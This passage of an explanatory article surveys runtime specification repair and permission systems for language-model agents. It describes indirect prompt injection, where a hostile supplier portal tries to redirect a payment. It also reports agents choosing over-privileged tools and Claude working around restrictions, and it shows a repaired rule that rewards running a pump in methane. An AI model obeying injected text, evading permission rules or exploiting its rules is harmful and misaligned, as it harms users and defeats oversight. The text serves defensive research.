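- A controller exists that meets the new guarantees whenever the new assumptions hold.
- The new assumptions allow everything that the old ones allowed.
- The new guarantees allow everything that the old ones allowed.

These properties ensure that the system can follow its new rules, but they don't ensure that the new rules prevent the harm. For instance, the repaired high-water rule doesn't limit how far the water may rise while methane is present. In the simulated mine, the water counts as high at 10 units and cannot exceed 18, and the fastest inflow raises it from 10 to 18 in four steps. Methane has a 25% chance of clearing at each step, so it has about a 32% chance of still being present four steps later.

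In an extended version, Georgescu and colleagues added the goal that high water must always clear eventually. No controller can guarantee this if methane might stay forever, so they also had to assume that the mine is repeatedly free of methane for two steps in a row. A monitor can never show that this assumption is false, because the methane could still clear later. It can only warn when no such period has occurred for a long time.

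### Results in the simulated mine

Georgescu and colleagues trained the controllers in a mine where the separation assumption held, then tested them in one where it sometimes failed. The learning controllers trained for 200,000 steps, and the results are averages over 10 random seeds. Success means meeting the repaired guarantees. The reward is negative because it consists of penalties for electricity, switching the pump and high water.

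| Controller | Success in training | Success in deployment | Reward in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no learning | 1.00 | 0.00 | −821 |
| Controller built from the repaired rules, no learning | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1,018 |
| Learner without a shield | 0.00 | 0.00 | −672 |
| Learner with a fixed shield for one rule (two versions) | 0.00 | 0.00 | −669 and −814 |
| Learner with a fixed shield for both rules | 1.00 | 0.00 | −747 |
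| Learner with the adaptive shield | 1.00 | 1.00 | −765 |

The adaptive shield replaced 19% of the learner's actions in deployment. The learner with the adaptive shield was as successful as the controller built from the repaired rules, and its costs were 25% lower. Two other learning methods, which train a system to respect constraints but do not block its actions, succeeded in training and then almost always failed in deployment, with scores of 0.01.

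The two shields for a single rule had already failed in training, so their scores don't measure the effect of a false assumption. The fixed shield for both rules is a better test. It let the learner's action through whenever the rules conflicted, and the learner then ran the pump in methane. The reward encouraged this because it penalized high water but not methane. The system spent about 99% of its time in states without a conflict, but a single violation made an episode count as a failure.

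The comparison does not include a learner with a fixed shield built from the repaired rules. Those rules differ from the originals only when the water is high and methane is present, so such a shield would have allowed the same actions as the adaptive one, both before and after the repair. The lower costs therefore come from learning when to pump, not from changing the rules. The procedure is useful when nobody has thought of the conflict, since an engineer who had written "pump when the water is high, unless there is methane" at the start would not have needed a repair.

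### A measure that moves with the rules

No controller could have scored 1.00 under the original guarantees once high water and methane coincided. Georgescu and colleagues therefore had good reason to measure success against the repaired guarantees, and they did so for every controller. But this standard changed along with the system, so the perfect score is weaker evidence of safety.

If the procedure had weakened the methane rule instead, the adaptive shield would have run the pump in explosive gas and could still have scored 1.00 under its own repaired rules. Researchers could show the difference by counting the steps on which the pump ran in methane and the steps on which the water reached its maximum, since neither count depends on the repair.

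### A submarine with less oxygen than expected

The second test used Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The original specification assumed that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step, but consumption doubled once the oxygen had fallen to 48 of 64 units. After weakening the assumption, the system could no longer guarantee all its goals, so it dropped the rescue of divers at the two deepest levels and kept the rule that oxygen must never run out.

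The submarine moves four units of depth per step, so the oxygen needed for each rescue is easy to calculate.

| Depth of the diver | Steps there and back | Oxygen at the normal rate | Oxygen at double the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| 44 | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| 68 | 34 | 34 | 68 |
| 92 | 46 | 46 | 92 |

With 64 units of oxygen, the submarine can reach all four levels at the normal rate but only the upper two if the rate stays doubled, so the repair removed only the goals that had become impossible.

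Over five seeds, the adaptive shield had a success score of 1.00 after the change, and a fixed shield based on the original assumption scored 0.00. A shield that had the repaired rules from the start also scored 1.00, with an average reward of 75.6 compared with 58.8 for the adaptive shield. With so few seeds, the difference in reward may be due to chance. The success score covers only the oxygen rule, so it does not fall when the system abandons a diver.

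The timing of the change made the test easier. With 48 units of oxygen left, the submarine can surface from any depth, because even the deepest level, 92, requires only 46 units at the doubled rate. A submarine that dives straight to 92 arrives with 41 units, which the original shield allows because surfacing should take only 23. If consumption doubled at that moment, the submarine would run out of oxygen whatever its new rules were. The procedure could still find rules the submarine could follow, but only by weakening the oxygen rule. Like the train on wet rails, the submarine has to detect the change while it still has enough margin to respond.

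### Repairs that can only weaken the rules

The last two of the four proved properties mean that a repair never tightens a rule, so repairs can make the rules drift only in the permissive direction. Suppose the mine pump's motor wears out and needs more than two steps to lower the water. This violates the pumping assumption, and the repair may have to drop the goal of clearing high water. If a mechanic then replaces the motor, the goal is achievable again, but the procedure does not restore it. Further violations can remove more rules. Each repair may be a reasonable response to what the monitor observed, but together they can leave a specification that no longer prevents the harm.

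Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) point out in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* that dropping every assumption and guarantee is formally a valid repair. No observation can then violate an assumption, and any controller meets an empty list of guarantees. The 2025 procedure is unlikely to produce such a repair because it tries smaller changes first, but it could if they all failed.

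The procedure therefore has no outer bound. Engineers prove in advance that the train shield of Feng and colleagues is safe for any correct bounds it may learn, but no such proof covers rules that a program has yet to write. Designers could add an outer bound by forbidding repairs from weakening certain rules, such as the methane rule. If the system could not meet its guarantees without weakening one of these rules, it would have to report this and switch to a fallback, such as turning the pump off and alerting the miners.

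### Choosing between repairs

The 2026 paper proposes criteria for choosing among valid repairs:

- If two repairs have equivalent assumptions, the one with the stronger guarantees is better.
- If two repairs have equivalent guarantees, the one with the stronger assumptions is better.
- If each repair keeps a guarantee that the other gives up, logic alone cannot rank them, and someone who knows the application has to choose.

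The mine pump illustrates the last criterion. A program that works only from the logical formulas cannot rank an explosion as worse than a delay in pumping, so it should keep both repairs and leave the choice to a person.

Another example shows how much the choice of assumption matters. An arbiter on a computer chip gives two devices access to a shared data connection, called a bus. It has four guarantees. Two require that each device eventually gets access after requesting it. The other two require that the arbiter never grants access to both devices at once and never grants access while inactive. The specification assumes that the arbiter is always active.

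Suppose the arbiter becomes inactive for a moment. If the repair deletes the assumption, the arbiter might stay inactive forever, so it could not guarantee access to a waiting device. An earlier method by Buckworth and colleagues solved this by also dropping the rule against granting access while inactive, but then the signal that is supposed to stop the arbiter no longer does.

A better repair replaces "always active" with "active again eventually". The devices may have to wait longer, but all four guarantees still hold. This repair fits the observation equally well, since a brief interruption is no evidence that the arbiter will stay inactive forever. The drawback is that "eventually" sets no deadline, so a device could wait for an hour even though the assumption and the guarantee of access are both satisfied.

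### Why a stronger assumption may be preferable

The preference for stronger assumptions is uncommon. Researchers usually look for the weakest assumptions under which a system can meet its guarantees, because such a system works in more environments. Georgescu and colleagues argue that seeking the weakest assumptions can backfire when a system repeatedly repairs itself based on a few observations.

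Suppose two assumptions, P and Q, are each enough to preserve every guarantee, and nothing the system has observed contradicts either. The system keeps only Q because Q alone is weaker than both together. If Q later turns out to be false, the system has to weaken its assumptions again, and they may then be too weak to preserve every guarantee. If it had kept both, it could have dropped Q and preserved every guarantee with P.

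A small example with two signals from the environment, a and b, shows that weakening two sufficient assumptions to one that both imply can make it insufficient. The system can meet its guarantees if at least one signal is on at every step. It can also meet them under the separate assumption that a comes on again and again. It cannot meet them if the only assumption is that one signal or the other comes on again and again.

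Stronger assumptions also fail more often. The final repair of the arbiter assumes that the arbiter becomes active again and that it is inactive only when no device is requesting or has been granted access. The first request during an inactive period would violate the second assumption and trigger another repair, even though the system can meet all four guarantees without that assumption. Preferring strong assumptions therefore protects guarantees but leads to more frequent repairs, each of which could introduce a mistake.

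In all five of their test problems, the search found a better repair by these criteria than a simpler method that only deletes rules. Georgescu and colleagues report that the mine pump repair preserves all the original guarantees, but the specification they list loosens the methane rule, so that the pump may run in methane if the water is also high at that step. The specification keeps the high-water rule and also assumes that high water and methane never coincide while the pump is running.

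A controller can exploit this combination. If it turns the pump on when both dangers are present, it makes its own assumption false and is no longer bound by its guarantees. If it leaves the pump off, the high-water rule and the methane rule may conflict at the next step. The specification therefore rewards the dangerous action. The goal *cooperate* is meant to prevent this kind of behavior, as with the football coach who injures a player to escape a promise. Someone who knows the application should check a repair even when the program reports that no guarantee was lost.

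There may not be time for such a check during operation, and the search itself is slow. The program examined 4,571 candidate specifications for the mine pump, which has only three on/off variables. Georgescu and colleagues conclude that their method is currently too slow to use at runtime, and they suggest predicting likely failures and computing the repairs in advance. Engineers would then also have time to review each repair before the system could use it, as the FDA reviews planned changes to medical devices before manufacturers make them.

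### Restoring a requirement when conditions improve

*Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu, Koe and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that repairs only weaken rules. Its system relaxes a requirement when conditions deteriorate and tightens it again when they improve. Designers specify the best version of each requirement and the weakest acceptable one, and the system must keep the requirement within these two limits.

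They tested the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. If the vehicle loses sight of the pipeline, it should regain sight of it within 5 seconds, or within 15 at worst. It should have more than 100 newtons of thrust, or more than 50 at worst. When the water becomes murky or a thruster fails, an optimisation program uses a model of the vehicle to find the smallest relaxation of the requirements that lets the vehicle meet them, along with the actions needed to do so. When the water clears or the thruster recovers, the program looks for the strictest requirements the vehicle can meet.

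In 100 random scenarios, the vehicle inspected an average of 86.10 m of pipeline with the new method and 49.63 m with an existing method. The new method's results also varied more, with a standard deviation of 36.68 m compared with 23.30 m. The existing method used a fixed action for each problem, such as diving several metres after losing sight of the pipeline, while the new one planned its actions with the model. The experiment does not separate the benefit of better planning from that of flexible requirements.

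Chu and colleagues also measured how well each vehicle met the weakest acceptable requirement. This standard is relaxed, like the mine pump's repaired guarantees, but the designers fixed it beforehand, so the system could not improve its score by relaxing the standard further.

The method depends on recognising when conditions have changed. Checking continuously whether the vehicle could meet a stricter requirement would take too much computing, so the system waits for designated events, such as an improvement in visibility. If a sensor wrongly reports clear water, the system may restore a requirement that the vehicle cannot meet. The calculations added an average of 0.35 seconds to each control cycle, out of the 0.5 seconds available. The program found no solution in fewer than 2% of adaptation cycles, for which Chu and colleagues suggest remedies such as a simple fallback.

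They consider the method unsuitable for safety-critical requirements that allow no compromise, such as collision avoidance in a car. It could still be useful for the less critical goals of a system that also has strict limits. In Seaquest, for example, the submarine could resume rescuing divers at the two deepest levels once its oxygen consumption returned to normal, while the oxygen rule stayed fixed. The repaired high-water rule in the mine does not need such a mechanism because it requires the same behaviour as the original rule as soon as the methane is gone.

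### Tolerating a limited number of violations

A system can also tolerate some violations without changing its rules. Bloem and colleagues describe a method by Ehlers and Topcu for constructing k-resilient controllers. Such a controller meets all its guarantees if at most k violations of its assumptions occur between violation-free periods that are long enough for the system to recover. If tolerating violations of one assumption makes it harder to tolerate violations of another, the method lists the best available combinations for the designer to choose from.

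The number of violations a system can tolerate depends on how much slack its guarantees have. A submarine that travels to depth 92 and back at the normal rate returns with 18 units of oxygen. If consumption doubles on some steps, it can tolerate 17 such steps and still surface with one unit left, and it can then recover by refilling its tank. The arbiter can wait through any finite number of inactive steps because its guarantees of access have no deadline. The mine pump cannot tolerate high water and methane occurring together even once, because its two rules conflict at the next step.

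Tolerating some violations of an assumption can prevent unnecessary repairs. In the 2025 procedure, a single observation that contradicts an assumption triggers a repair, even if the cause is one wrong sensor reading. A system with some slack could keep its rules and start a repair only when violations became more frequent than it was designed to tolerate. But it must start the repair before it uses up its slack. For example, a submarine that began a repair only after its 17th step at the doubled rate might no longer have enough oxygen to surface.

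## Permission rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out a task by calling tools, which are functions that read an email, change a file or send a payment. Nobody can reliably predict which call the model will propose next, so developers restrict its calls with permission rules. *Agentao* (2026) describes a system in which a program outside the model checks every proposed call and allows it, refuses it or asks the user. This program is a safety filter, and the calls it allows form the envelope.

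The rules protect against the agent's own mistakes and against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page the agent reads. Even a hijacked model cannot make a call the rules forbid. But whoever writes the rules assumes that they cover what the task will need, that hostile data cannot alter them, and that the user pays attention when approving exceptions.

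Suppose a company's agent is asked to pay this month's invoice from Acme, a supplier. Acme normally emails its invoices, but this month its email only refers to a new supplier portal, which is not on the agent's list. If the portal is legitimate, it shows a bill for $1,200, payable to Acme's usual bank account. If it is malicious, it shows the same bill but says that Acme's bank details have changed and gives an attacker's account.

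### A fixed list of permissions

An administrator, a developer or the user writes a fixed list of permissions before the agent receives any task, and only a person can narrow or widen it. If the list covers Acme's emails and its usual account but not the portal, the agent cannot open the portal page, so it neither pays the honest bill nor reads the hostile instructions.

A looser list that allowed any web page and any payment would let the agent pay the legitimate bill, but the agent might also pay the attacker. A list that allows any page but only payments to accounts on file works for both versions of the portal, but it would block payments to Acme's new account if Acme changed its bank. Because the same list applies to every task, an agent that should only summarise emails could still pay any supplier on file.

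Agents sometimes use permissions they don't need. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases when a less powerful one would have been enough.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) tested two fixed lists of forbidden actions on an agent given 20 tasks with files and emails on a Linux computer. Without any rules, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks. With a list that forbade only deletion, it completed an average of 12.2, but the list did not stop inappropriate actions such as following instructions in a planted message to forward security emails. With a list that forbade every change to files or emails, the agent completed none, because every task required a change.

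### A policy written for each task

In Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, a language model writes a new policy for each request before the agent starts. The model receives the request, the tools' documentation and information the developers trust, such as email addresses and file names, but not the contents of emails. An ordinary program then enforces the policy. Nothing the agent reads during the task can narrow or widen the policy.

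With Conseca, the agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks, about as many as with the looser fixed list. Conseca also blocked the forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails", where the user had arguably asked for it. The attack was a single planted email, so this result is weak evidence of how often other attacks would succeed.

For the invoice, the model would probably allow the agent to read Acme's emails and make one payment to the account on file. The model would have had no information about the portal, so the program would refuse to open it and give the agent the reason. The prototype gives users no way to override a refusal. As with the strict fixed list, the genuine bill would stay unpaid, and the agent would not read the hostile instructions. The advantage over a fixed list is that the agent can make payments only in tasks that require one.

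The portal is an example of a general problem. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that a policy written at the start of a task cannot realistically list every file, address and action the task might require. Having a language model write the policy also makes the policy less predictable. *MetaPermit* (2026) notes that a model can write different policies for similar tasks, so an agent might be allowed to open the portal one month but not the next.

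*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to Conseca that can use information the agent finds during a task. In one example, a policy for paying an Acme invoice requires the agent to read the list of invoices first. The agent may then pay only Acme, and only an amount that matches the invoice. The model that writes the policy does not need to know the amount, because the enforcing program looks it up later.

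Sapien can also postpone writing part of a policy. If the user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the model writes the rules for those tasks only after the agent has fetched the list. The agent's permissions then grow because of what it has read, but only if the user named the source in the request. Tiffany and colleagues reason that such a user trusts the list as much as the request itself. If the user had told the agent to follow the instructions on Acme's portal, a hostile page could therefore have shaped the rules.

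Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies by assuming that an attacker had taken full control of the agent, then checking whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 short tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of the attacks, while a per-task list of permitted tools ruled out 83% to 87%. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, the attacks used tools that the tasks needed. Sapien ruled out 65% of these attacks, and the tool list ruled out 32%.

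### A policy updated during the task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the policy change as the agent learns more. A language model writes the first version from the user's request. After a tool call that may have produced relevant information, the model reads the result, including any hostile text in it, and proposes an update. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, then compares the proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the update is a narrowing when

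A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An update that only narrows the set of permitted calls takes effect automatically. An update that would allow even one new call counts as an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the set can therefore only shrink, even if an attacker has completely misled the model. By contrast, the mine pump's repair procedure could weaken rules by itself but never tighten them.

In the invoice example, the model reads Acme's email and proposes adding the portal. The solver identifies this as an expansion and passes it to the approver. Once the agent has read the honest bill, the model can limit the payment to $1,200 without asking. If the page is hostile, the model may propose adding the attacker's account, which is another expansion.

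If the approver is a setting that denies every request to expand permissions, the legitimate bill goes unpaid, and if it approves every request, the attacker may get the money. A person reviewing the requests has to accept the new portal and reject the new account to get both cases right, even though both announcements appear to come from Acme.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with every expansion approved, to simulate a careless user. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without Progent. On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone reduced attack success to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules that the model wrote before reading any outside data. When a security-conscious person reviewed the initial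 policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions.

Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks depend on data that the agent finds along the way, so the benchmark rarely tests the situation that updates are meant for. *Trident* (2026) introduces the ReplanInject benchmark, where in 43 of 45 tasks part of the plan depends on the same content that carries the attack. When every update was approved, 7.0% to 41.8% of attacks on Progent succeeded, depending on the language model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) had already warned that hostile tool results may lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its constraints.

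### Limits that the user cannot override

*Trident* also presents a defence of the same name, in which an administrator writes a root policy that neither the agent nor the user can widen. In one example, the root policy allows payments only to suppliers on file and only up to $5,000. Within these limits, a language model that never sees untrusted data writes a narrower policy for each task.

The administrator also prepares rules with a blank, such as "one payment to the account in a supplier's record", where the account stays blank until the agent looks up the supplier. As with the changes to medical devices that the FDA authorises in advance, someone checks the range of allowed values before the exact value is known.

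If the root policy allows new websites, the user can approve opening Acme's portal, but the approval covers only that one call. A separate model with no permissions then reads the page. It gives the planning model only answers from a short, fixed list, such as which supplier on file sent the bill. The planning model cannot see other values, such as the amount, but it can insert them into a payment.

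The agent pays the account in Acme's record if the page is honest. If the page is hostile, the root policy blocks payment to the attacker's account without asking the user, who might approve it by mistake. A hostile page could still inflate the bill to as much as $5,000, but the money would go to Acme. If Acme really has changed its bank, the agent cannot pay the new account until someone updates the record.

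The table compares the defences on runs under attack, all using the language model GPT-4.1. CaMeL, an earlier defence, writes a complete program for the task before the agent reads any outside data. The completion figures come from runs in which every approval request was granted, while the attack figures assume a user who rejects every request naming the attacker's target.

| Defence | AgentDojo, tasks completed | AgentDojo, successful attacks | ReplanInject, tasks completed | ReplanInject, successful attacks |
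|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 34.1% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 46.4% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 64.0% | 1.4% | 35.4% | 11.9% |
| Trident | 64.0% | 0.0% | 54.2% | 0.0% |

Progent fails in some runs even with this attentive user, probably because approving an expansion adds a rule, and a broad rule can later allow a call that the user never saw. An approval in Trident covers only one exact call.

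The tests use older models because the newest ones resist most such attacks without outside rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack without a defence, though 12.9% of the ReplanInject attacks succeeded against it.

### Legitimate work that the rules block

CaMeL let no attack through, but it completed only 116 of 1,215 ReplanInject runs with GPT-4.1. In 574 runs, it refused a call because the call depended on untrusted data, even though the call contained nothing from the attacker. CaMeL's rule assumes the plan can be written before the agent reads anything, which is false for nearly all of these tasks.

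Sapien's policies reduced task completion much less. On AgentDojo, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than they did without a policy. Some failures came from trivial mismatches. For example, one policy required "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, but the database listed "London Luxury".

Trident completed only 22% to 41% of attacked runs in tasks where the content determines which actions to take. Strict rules rarely caused the failures directly. Of the 48 failed runs the researchers examined, only one failed because the planning model needed text that Trident had hidden from it. In most of the others, a model had chosen the wrong record or tool, answered a question incorrectly or stopped too early.

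Refusing a call does not always stop the agent from pursuing the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. This is useful if the user objected only to the method, but not if they objected to the action itself. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had in some cases worked around a restriction instead of stopping, with minimal real-world impact. Rules must therefore also cover other ways to achieve a forbidden result, and a fixed list is unlikely to include them all.

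### Users who approve without reading

Permission prompts protect users only if they read them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Most of these prompts were probably harmless, so the rates alone do not prove that users were careless.

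An experiment described in the 2026 article provides better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts.

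Users look more closely at plans than at individual permission requests. They rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Asking users to approve a whole plan may therefore use their attention better than asking them to approve every command.

Many users avoid permission prompts. In the pre-screening for a small user study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

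A fixed list of permissions also drifts when users choose "Always Allow". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that such choices silently widen what the agent may do. A user who permanently allows the agent to use Acme's portal, in order to pay a legitimate bill in March, has also allowed it to use the portal in June, when an attacker may have taken over the site. *Always-On Agents* (2026) uses the term "privilege drift" for a permission granted for one purpose that gradually extends to another.

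Permission rules can drift until they allow almost any command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that allowed some shell commands in advance. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as allowing any Python program.

Inattentive users would weaken Trident too, though the root policy limits the damage. *Trident* estimates that if users wrongly approved one in ten of the requests that showed the attacker's call, at most 0.6% of ReplanInject attacks would succeed. Anthropic's testers approved more than eight in ten dangerous commands. At that rate, the share of successful attacks would be closer to the 3.4% to 4.8% that *Trident* measured when every request was approved.

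Experienced users seem to turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). This way of supervising can work when users can undo a mistake, as with most edits to code, but interrupting the agent is too late once it has paid an attacker.

In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most permission prompts with a classifier by default. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the testers. In an earlier evaluation, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the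 agent goes back to prompting the user. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.
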